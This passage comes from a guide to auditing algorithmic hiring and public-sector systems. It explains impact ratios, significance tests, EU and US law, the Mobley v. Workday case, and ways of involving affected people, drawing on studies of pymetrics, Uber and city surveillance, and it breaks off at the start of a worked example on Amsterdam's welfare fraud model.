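If the two groups had the same chance, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time. By convention, statisticians call a gap of that size significant. Here z is 2.89, so random variation is a poor explanation for the gap, though the test doesn't show what caused it.

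The ratio and the test measure different things, as a few invented results show:

| Women who advanced | Men who advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.89 |
| 18 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | 1.99 |
| 19 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| 4,800 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 |

With ten applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.60 means very little. Fisher's exact test is more reliable than the z-test for samples this small. With 10,000 in each group, a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant even though the ratio is close to 1. The third row shows the retailer's whole process after the vendor's adjustment. If recruiters had invited one more woman, the gap would no longer have been significant, which is a good reason not to treat 1.96 as a strict cutoff.

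An auditor can study causation more easily than an applicant can. Mobley had no access to the software, so he relied on having been rejected more than 100 times, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The court accepted this as enough to let the case continue. The consultancy's counts at each step already separate the tool's effect from the recruiters'.

### Why a failing ratio is not a finding of illegality

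The four-fifths rule is a screening device. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 has broken no law if the procedure is job-related and necessary and nobody can point to a workable alternative. An employer could still lose a case with a ratio of 0.96 if the sample is large and the practice has no justification.

The rule also covers only favourable outcomes. Suppose a basic eligibility check passes 97% of women and 99% of men. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.98, yet the check rejects women three times as often as men. For a step that nearly everyone passes, the consultancy should also report the rejection rates.

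A criterion should therefore specify what the retailer must do when the threshold is crossed and leave the verdict to a court. It might require the retailer to document the cause of the gap and the justification for it within 30 days whenever the ratio falls below 0.8 and z reaches 1.96. Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms but will miss real gaps in jobs with few applicants. A retailer that hires five people a year for a role would need to combine several years of data or rely on a review of the procedure.

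### One vendor, 1,746 positions

The choice of unit can reverse a result. Suppose the retailer also uses the tool to hire warehouse staff:

| Job | Women who advanced | Men who advanced | Lower rate / higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, against women | 2.89 |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75, against men | 2.12 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95, against women | 0.50 |

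Each job fails the four-fifths rule with a significant gap, but the combined figures pass. Combining jobs can also create a gap that no job has. Suppose one job accepts 20% of applicants and another accepts 60%, with the same rates for women and men. If 160 of 200 women but only 40 of 200 men apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, then 28% of women and 52% of men are accepted overall. The ratio is 0.54, even though neither job has a gap.

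*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the first of these patterns in data from pymetrics, the screening company whose paid audit drew objections from other researchers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The data covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

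Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.525 / 0.583, or about 0.90, which passes the 0.8 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately and counted it as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions.

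Some of those 136 are probably false alarms. If the two groups were treated equally in all 772 comparisons, about 19 comparisons would still reach z = 1.96 against one particular group by chance (772 × 0.025). Comparing Black applicants with whichever group did best raises that number, and also requiring a ratio below 0.8 lowers it. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

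The correction uses each position's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, the four below 0.05 are significant. The correction compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It keeps every value up to the last one that is within its limit, which here leaves 0.004 and 0.015 as significant.

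After correction, 82 of the 772 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the corrected figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

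An auditor who examines one job at one employer runs only one test, so doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. Someone auditing the vendor should report both the corrected and uncorrected figures. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose a few suspicious employers and investigate them further.

### The case for combining positions

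pymetrics's own researchers had earlier published combined results and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny. A vendor could defend that choice on several grounds. Large samples leave little room for chance, many positions have too few Black applicants to test, and the vendor is selling one product and not 1,746. New York's audit rules also seem to allow a vendor to merge several employers' data.

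Bommasani and colleagues reply that the federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job and were written to detect discrimination by a single employer. This is convincing for pymetrics, which builds its models around each client's own employees. The combined ratio of 0.90 doesn't describe any actual job. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem, since only architecture and engineering jobs had group ratios below 0.8. A vendor that sells every client the same model has a better case for reporting a combined figure, but it should still report each job's ratio as well, because applicants and cutoffs differ between jobs.

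The study had no recorded race for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people, and they are probably right, since nobody can flag a position without data. The percentage affected is less certain, because positions with good records may differ from the rest, and people who state their race may differ from people who do not.

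Many of the decisions were also outside US jurisdiction. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave none, and the most common city was London. The study therefore applies a US standard to a global product and does not count violations of US law. The researchers could not tell whether the models predicted job performance or how employers used the recommendations. Some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two, so their real cutoffs may have been different.

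The earlier audit, which pymetrics funded, examined seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both studies can be correct, because a model may satisfy the constraint on its developers' data and still produce a gap among actual applicants. "The vendor tests each model for adverse impact before release" and "each job's ratio among real applicants is at least 0.8" are separate criteria, and pymetrics could have met the first while failing the second for dozens of positions.

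### Applicants whom every model rejects

Discrimination law compares groups, so it offers little to a person whom the same vendor's software rejects everywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four pymetrics positions received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, the figure would be about 0.418⁴, or 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, whereas independent decisions would have left almost nobody without one.

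One cause is that applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so each model uses the same results. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent across companies. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the experimenters designed their résumés to be about equally attractive. Real applicants vary, and some of those whom pymetrics always rejected may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for.

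No criterion drawn from disparate-impact law would detect this. The consultancy could still ask the vendor how many of its clients share a model and report the answer as a finding, without issuing a formal opinion.

### Justification and the less discriminatory alternative

Once a gap passes the threshold, the retailer has to show why it needs the procedure. Saving recruiters' time would not be enough, since choosing applicants at random would also do that. A criterion for justification could require a study, based on recent data, showing that higher scores go with better performance in this job at the cutoff the retailer uses.

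A less discriminatory alternative is another procedure that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity. Suppose the vendor can supply a version of the model that doesn't use the video. Of the past hires the current version would have advanced, 60% stayed for six months, compared with 59% for the version without video. Removing the video also raises the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.85. With only a few hundred past hires, a one-point difference in retention is probably due to chance, so the retailer would struggle to explain why it kept the video.

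Harder cases have no numerical answer. If the alternative cut the figure to 55%, the company, not the auditor, should decide whether the smaller gap was worth the extra staff turnover. The auditor can check that the company made this decision. A workable criterion is that the retailer or vendor compared several versions before deployment, recorded the performance and impact ratio of each, and gave a reason for its choice. US lenders already search for alternatives in this way. The alternative must be a new procedure applied equally to everyone, because Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoffs for women and men.

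Outsiders struggle to judge whether an alternative existed. Bommasani and colleagues had millions of scores and still could not tell, because they had not seen which other models pymetrics could have built at a similar cost. To assess this, an auditor needs access to the vendor's development records.

### European law

EU equality law resembles the US test but has no four-fifths rule. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold. The Barcelona audit therefore used 0.80 as a benchmark and reported significance and sample sizes next to each ratio. The ratio of 0.786 for women in mid-salary vacancies was a reason to investigate,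 but only a court could have decided whether the practice was unlawful.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classifies hiring software as high-risk and imposes duties on the provider (the vendor) and the deployer, whether or not anyone can show a disparity. Amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The provider of a high-risk system has to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a vendor of hiring software does this itself, without an outside body. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also has to examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps against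 them. The Act sets no limit on acceptable bias, and a vendor could complete the assessment properly without seeing the call centre's impact ratio.

A fundamental-rights impact assessment is the deployer's job, before first use. In the 2024 text it has to cover:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
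- the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

Sharma and Molamohammadi list impact assessments as a general duty of deployers, but Article 27 of the 2024 text requires them only of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Unlike a public employment agency, a private retailer filling call-centre jobs would not have to carry out the assessment. It would still have to assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants about it.

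These provisions also need to be turned into audit criteria, as the ban on discrimination was. "Arrangements for complaints" could become a criterion that any rejected applicant can reach a named person who can see the score and change the decision. Because the 2026 package amended the Act, the consultancy should work from the current consolidated text and record its date. The rules on indirect discrimination already apply, but the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the consultancy can report that the retailer is not ready for those duties, but not that the retailer has breached them.

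### Whether the vendor is liable

US employment law mostly addresses employers, but a vendor may have designed the practice that causes the gap. *Mobley v. Workday* is a test case on whether such a vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none.

In July 2024 the court allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to Workday's software their traditional function of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The court contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The court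 dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order does not establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, also let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday denied the allegations, saying that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

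The current dispute is about the unit of analysis. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim over age, which the court provisionally approved in May 2025, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse the classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

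- The three challenged features came from two different companies, used different training data, and work according to each customer's settings.
- For most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job.
- The data that the plaintiffs obtained does not include age.
- Applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

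The court has not ruled on any of this, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. The scale is also uncertain. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected using Workday's software at about 1.1 billion, but that figure does not show how many rejections involved AI.

An auditor does not have to wait for the ruling, because several of these arguments depend on missing records. The consultancy can require the retailer to log, for every application, whether the tool scored it, which version and settings were used, and whether a person looked at it before any rejection. It can also count the rejections that applicants received within an hour of applying or in the middle of the night. Many such rejections would suggest that the tool is making decisions, even if the sales contract describes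 it differently.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The planned withdrawal of the EEOC's part of the 1978 guidelines would be one result. Lending rules have already changed. According to the consumer-law organisation NCLC, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had since 1977 included an "effects test" for practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The rule states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision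 and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

A regulator's rule does not settle what the statute means. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to prohibit disparate impact, and that borrowers can sue lenders directly. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* expects lawsuits over the change that could last for years.

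Disparate impact has a firmer basis in hiring, which Regulation B does not cover. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it by rule, although a court could narrow it or hold it unconstitutional. *Mobley* is a private lawsuit, so it does not depend on EEOC enforcement.

### Auditing against a contested standard

The retailer should keep the impact ratio in the audit even if federal agencies no longer care about it, because the company recruits in several states and any rejected applicant can sue. It is safer to audit against the strictest standard that currently binds any part of the operation. The retailer's contract with the consultancy should name the statute, the guidance and the date of each, so that neither side can switch standards after seeing the figures.

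The consultancy should also report its measurements separately from its legal conclusions. The report should give the number of applicants and the number selected for each group, job and version of the tool. Readers can then recalculate the result under a different threshold or unit if the law changes, for example if the four-fifths rule is dropped, which they couldn't do from a finding of "compliant" alone.

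A finding on the hiring tool might read: "At the tool's cutoff for call-centre jobs, 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced (ratio 0.60, z = 2.89). This disparity exceeds the agreed threshold for review. The retailer supplied no evidence that the score predicts job performance, and no record that it considered alternatives. We express no opinion on whether this breaches Title VII." The consultancy can defend each sentence with documents, and the retailer's lawyers can then take up the legal question.

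Where experts disagree about the right unit or comparison, the consultancy can report the main result under each option and explain which one it relied on. It should limit these to a few alternatives chosen in advance, since a report with twenty versions of the ratio lets readers pick the one they prefer. Some criteria can stay the same under any reading of the law. The retailer needs to know which applicants the tool scored, why it uses the score and who can correct a mistake, regardless of whether the eventual claim concerns disparate impact, intentional discrimination or the AI Act.

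## Involving the people the system affects

So far, a lawyer and a statistician have written the consultancy's criteria from statutes and guidelines, without consulting any applicants. The women who gave up at the video step know why they did, and probably nobody at the vendor or the retailer does.

The people a system affects can contribute at every stage of an audit. They can help decide what counts as harm, since an applicant may mind being filmed in a shared bedroom more than being rejected. They can propose tests, such as running the video step on a cheap phone with a poor connection, and supply evidence, such as timestamped rejection emails. They can also help interpret results. If a third of women leave at one step, those who left can tell an auditor whether the cause was faulty software or a reluctance to be filmed. Finally, they can judge whether the system should exist, as a council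 of welfare clients in Amsterdam did when it asked the city to stop a fraud-detection project.

Outsiders can easily miss harms that are obvious to the people affected. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i about using chatbots in class. When asked about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawai'i, ChatGPT mentioned a welcome, growing tensions and his death there in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. An auditor who checked the answer sentence by sentence might have found no error. The teachers also wanted a tool that traced the genealogy of the knowledge behind an answer, which matters in Hawaiian practice and involves more than listing links.

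### Four ways to involve people

| Method | What happens | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | People answer questions that the organisation has chosen | Low | The organisation records the meeting and changes nothing |
| Paid panel | Recruited individuals assess the system or a description of it | Moderate: fees, recruitment and materials | The members may never have faced such a decision |
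| User-reported failures | Anyone affected can report a problem | Cheap to open, expensive to sort and check | People cannot report a harm they do not notice |
| Community-led audit | An organised group chooses the questions with the auditor and helps gather and interpret the evidence | High: months or years of joint work | The results may reflect the group's most motivated members |

User reports work better with some structure. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people compare an image generator's outputs side by side, discuss them and file a report. Forty-five users tried it over three weeks. In earlier sessions with 11 people, all but one drew on their own lives only after being told to, though they often found harmful images when they did. A reporting form for the hiring tool should therefore ask what the applicant was doing and on what device, as well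 as what went wrong. Industry developers who saw the users' reports called them insightful and could imagine using the tool, but this doesn't show that they would fix problems because of it.

Reports also miss some harms, and better forms won't fix this. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that such methods depend on people experiencing a harm as harmful and being able to describe it. A rejected applicant can't tell from her own rejection that women as a group score lower, so the consultancy still has to compare scores across groups.

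A community-led audit shares more of the work with the people affected. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes Eticas's nine-step method, which runs from choosing a system to making recommendations. The community is involved throughout, but how much it does depends on the technique. Members can help design an experiment and take part in it, but in a source code review they mostly advise and observe. The auditor may also need the community's own contacts to reach people who distrust outsiders, and building trust takes time. The paper recommends fitting the audit's scope to the community's next planned action, such as a lawsuit, so that the audit produces evidence someone will use.

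### The Uber pay audit

The most thorough example comes from the UK, where Binns, Stein and colleagues audited Uber's pay without the company's cooperation in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). They worked for two years with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

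Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. The non-profit used this right on behalf of 258 drivers and obtained records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data arrived as 40 to 45 files, with no trip number to connect a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched fares and payments by time. Drivers helped the researchers work out what the columns meant.

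Fifteen drivers then met a researcher and an organiser to discuss some early charts. One chart showed hourly pay calculated in two ways. Uber counts working time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counts the time a driver spends logged in and waiting. The drivers called the tribunal's version "the real line", and the researchers kept both:

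| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Uber's definition | Tribunal's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Year before dynamic pricing | £37.01 | £22.20 |
| Year after | £35.91 | £19.06 |
| Change | −3% | −14% |

Dividing one column by the other gives the approximate share of their time that drivers spent earning, which fell from 60% to 53%. An auditor who accepted Uber's definition would have missed most of the fall in pay, because longer waits caused most of it.

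The drivers also suspected that Uber was taking more than 25% of fares. The company was right that its average cut per trip was no higher than that, but the median cut rose to 29%, some cuts exceeded 50%, and Uber took the largest shares from the most expensive trips. This pattern can make Uber's share of total fares higher than its average cut per trip. For example, if Uber took 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut would be 25%, but it would keep £17 of the £50, or 34%. Under the old fixed rate it would have kept £12.50. In the real data, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

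Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, 93 earned less per hour under it. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the whole decline. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the period, and the 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, may have joined because they already had complaints. The findings about Uber's share of the fare are firmer, since a share that varies from trip to trip is a direct result of the new pricing.

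If the retailer also recruits in the UK or the EU, rejected applicants there could request their own data in the same way. One person's data would reveal little about the tool, so someone would have to coordinate hundreds of requests and look after the data. Worker Info Exchange did this for the drivers, often using complaints to regulators and legal help when platforms resisted.

### A panel and a workshop

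Organised groups like this are rare, so auditors may have to recruit individuals. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people reason about public services that use AI. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each up to three of 13 scenarios, such as allocating public housing or detecting immigration fraud. The participants rated the risk of a mistake and identified the groups the system might harm.

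Their ratings varied plausibly between scenarios. They considered immigration fraud detection much riskier than optimising renewable energy, for example. Ratings also rose with the severity that the researchers had assigned to each scenario, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of severity. In 81.5% of responses, the participant named at least one group that the researchers expected to be at risk, but on average participants named only 51.6% of the expected groups. They usually identified race and national origin when the researchers considered them relevant, but identified gender only 50% of the time, age 43% and parental status 29%.

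These figures are a reason to ask several people separately before they discuss anything. If each person has a 29% chance of mentioning parents, the chance of missing them is 71% with one person and about 18% (0.71⁵) with five. This assumes their answers are independent, and a panel of similar people would do worse. The researchers wrote the list of expected groups, so some "misses" may be disagreements with the list.

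The study is weaker evidence about affected people, because the participants had no personal stake in the scenarios and the researchers had removed anyone who failed two questions about bias in AI. Before starting, participants read sample answers by a fictional social worker, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge may have steered them towards concerns about equality. The participants read descriptions and never tested any software. The study supports using lay panels to list possible harms, which someone then has to investigate.

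For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) worked with participants who had more personal experience but much less time. At a workshop during the EurIPS 2025 conference, 16 queer participants split into four groups, and each group spent 30 minutes analysing one case: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by personalised advertising, a content moderation system, or the work of labelling hateful material to train such systems. They sorted harms using the 4Cs, four categories originally devised for children's risks online: content (what a system produces), conduct (the behaviour it enables), contact (the connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms on which people use it).

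The group on content moderation asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. The group on the mental health chatbot worried that training it on therapists' transcripts could reproduce a history of treating queer identities as illnesses, but also thought it might help people who had no safe way to see a therapist. All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data.

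That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the worksheet took everyone through the same stages with questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not compare the workshop with a conventional audit of the same systems, so, as they note, they cannot show that it finds harms that technical audits miss. The participants also worked in AI and assessed types of system rather than a particular product. Researchers could test the method better by giving the same product to two teams, only one of which includes affected people, and having outsiders check both lists of harms.

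### Whom developers ask

Developers mostly involve people who might buy or use the product. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Typical users took part in 58% of the projects. In 32%, the practitioner said the system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% involved such people. The gap was wider for the general public, at 28% and 4%. The hiring tool's applicants could easily be left out in the same way, since the vendor's customers are retailers and the tool's daily users are recruiters.

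Practitioners did not involve a group significantly more often when they expected the system to affect it. When they involved outsiders, they mostly had them try prototypes or test usability, after the main decisions had been made. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its users or the people it affected. One explained that asking could be awkward because "we're going to get answers we don't want".

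The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and the recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it. The true shares may therefore be even lower. The survey covers development, not auditing, but it can still help auditors interpret a vendor's claim that it "consulted stakeholders", which may well mean only that some recruiters tested the interface.

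### When people ask for a system to stop

Involving people earlier may not be enough if the institution has no way to record what they say. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, call this the legibility trap. They argue that an agency can account only for what it has recorded, and that it chooses the categories for its records before it consults anyone. Those categories cover attendance figures and comments on data security, but not a demand that the system not be deployed. The agency therefore leaves that demand out of its records and can still truthfully report that it consulted the community. On this account, officials' good intentions don't help, and neither do more detailed records if the categories stay the same.

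Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents about three American systems. They looked at whether community members appeared in their own words, how officials described community input and justified decisions, where in a document it appeared, and what community sources included that official ones left out.

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool to score families when someone reports possible child maltreatment. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and listed six project-specific meetings. Its process evaluation listed consultations with staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but none with families whom the tool would score. An ethics review concluded that it was hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool. The review did not address whether signs of poverty should count as signs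 of risk, which affected families had questioned in separate research.

Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract that neither the public nor the city council had approved. By 2020 a coalition was opposing it at council hearings. The activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. In 2021 the city adopted an ordinance that requires a hearing and a council vote before police acquire new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

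Oakland, California, did better. Its ordinance requires council approval for surveillance technology. Before approving it, the council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any particular proposal, a commission outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual reports. They call this a partial escape. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

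The documents support part of the argument well. Allegheny's list of participants is good evidence that the county used "community" to mean mostly professionals, and anyone can compare the wording of the ordinances. But documents cannot show what people said in an untranscribed meeting, or whether an official quietly changed something afterwards, and Pandey and Saxena interviewed nobody. They also had to judge which absences mattered, and settled their disagreements by discussion without reporting how often they had agreed.

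The Detroit case fits the theory least well. Petty's objection survives in a local news report of the meeting, which Pandey and Saxena quote, and their own summary lists opposition to the contract among the things documented. The council heard a demand to stop and voted against it. That may have been a bad decision, and the reply sidestepped her point about race, but the vote did not remove her objection from the record. A news report also cannot show what the council's own minutes left out.

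Oakland's success also needs qualification, because the commission only makes recommendations and only the council can refuse a proposal. Pandey and Saxena mention that Oakland's ordinance also has an exception for exigent circumstances, so the exception alone cannot explain why Detroit did worse. Even with Oakland's demanding procedure, the council voted 7–1 in December 2025 to continue a network of nearly 300 Flock vehicle-tracking cameras that opponents wanted it to reject. According to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the city had still not executed the $2.25 million contract in August 2026.

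A demand to stop succeeded in San Diego. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) reports that the city council voted 7–0 on 16 November 2026 to break with Flock after public opposition. Pandey and Saxena say that one case of well-designed participation producing real accountability without outside legal authority would refute their argument. San Diego is not such a case, because the public pressed elected politicians who had the power to end the arrangement. It does suggest that a demand to stop is more likely to succeed when made to a body that can act on it than in a consultation run by the agency that wants the system.

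A private retailer has no council to overrule it, so the consultancy should find out early who could cancel the hiring tool and make sure any demand to cancel it reaches that person.

### Representativeness, burden and expertise

The people who take part may not represent everyone the system affects. Binns and colleagues found that 58% of their drivers were under 40, compared with 52% in a study co-written by an Uber employee and 32% of all private-hire drivers in London. Even if the ages had matched, the volunteers might not have held typical opinions of Uber. How much this matters depends on the claim. One applicant whose phone froze is enough to show that the video step can fail. To estimate how often it fails, the consultancy should contact a random sample of people who abandoned their applications and report how many replied. It should not rely on charities to speak for them, as Allegheny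 seems to have done with families.

Participation also takes time from people who may have little to spare. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning in Detroit. Zhao and colleagues note that teachers often lack the time, tools or training to check what chatbots produce, and they recommend treating audits as a community's shared work. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues criticise user-led audits for shifting the work onto individuals. The consultancy can pay people for their time, do the paperwork and calculations itself, and read existing complaints before asking anyone to repeat them. It should also tell participants what happened as a result. It would be kinder not to consult people if the retailer has already decided to ignore their answers.

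The objection about expertise is strongest when people explain why something happened. Some Uber drivers suspected that the app sent fewer jobs to anyone who turned jobs down. The researchers found that drivers whose hourly pay had held up did tend to accept slightly more jobs. This is consistent with the suspicion but does not prove it, since drivers who accept more jobs may wait less. The drivers had raised a good question, but answering it fully would have required access to Uber's system. Tools can help with some of the technical work. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes a project called PHAWM that provides workbenches for auditors without AI expertise, though an applicant doesn't need a workbench to explain why she closed the browser.

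### Recording objections and responses

An auditor can guard against losing awkward objections by keeping a log with one entry for each. Two invented entries for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection, in the person's own words | "The video froze twice, so I gave up." | "Nobody should have to be filmed to get a job answering phones." |
| Who raised it | A woman who left at the video step | A rejected applicant |
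| What the person wants | A change: another way to apply | A stop: no video scoring |
| What the auditor checked | The step failed on two of five common phones | The model uses the video; no test can settle whether it should |
| Who can decide | The retailer's head of recruitment | The retailer's board |
| Response and reason | Accepted: written option from 1 March | Refused: the board believes that video predicts performance, but supplied no evidence |
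| The person's reply | Satisfied if the option works | Not satisfied |
| Status | Open until the auditor retests | Unresolved; goes into the report |

The person who objected should confirm the first and third fields before anyone at the retailer sees them. Otherwise a demand to stop filming applicants can turn into "concerns about video quality", which the vendor could address with a software update. The auditor should keep names in a separate file and can group identical objections if the log shows how many people raised each one and what they wanted.

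The retailer may refuse a request, but it must give a reason, a date and the name of whoever decided. If it has not replied by the agreed deadline, the auditor records "no response" and publishes the entry.

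## Worked example: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, ran a similar test on its own caseworkers and consulted welfare recipients, but abandoned the model after a live trial in 2023. Much of this is public because the city gave journalists the code and ran the journalists' tests on city data.

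### What the city wanted

A caseworker who notices something odd in a welfare application can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city had reason to be careful about automating any part of this process because Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm and brought down the government in 2021.

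Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, describes the city's goals in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers.

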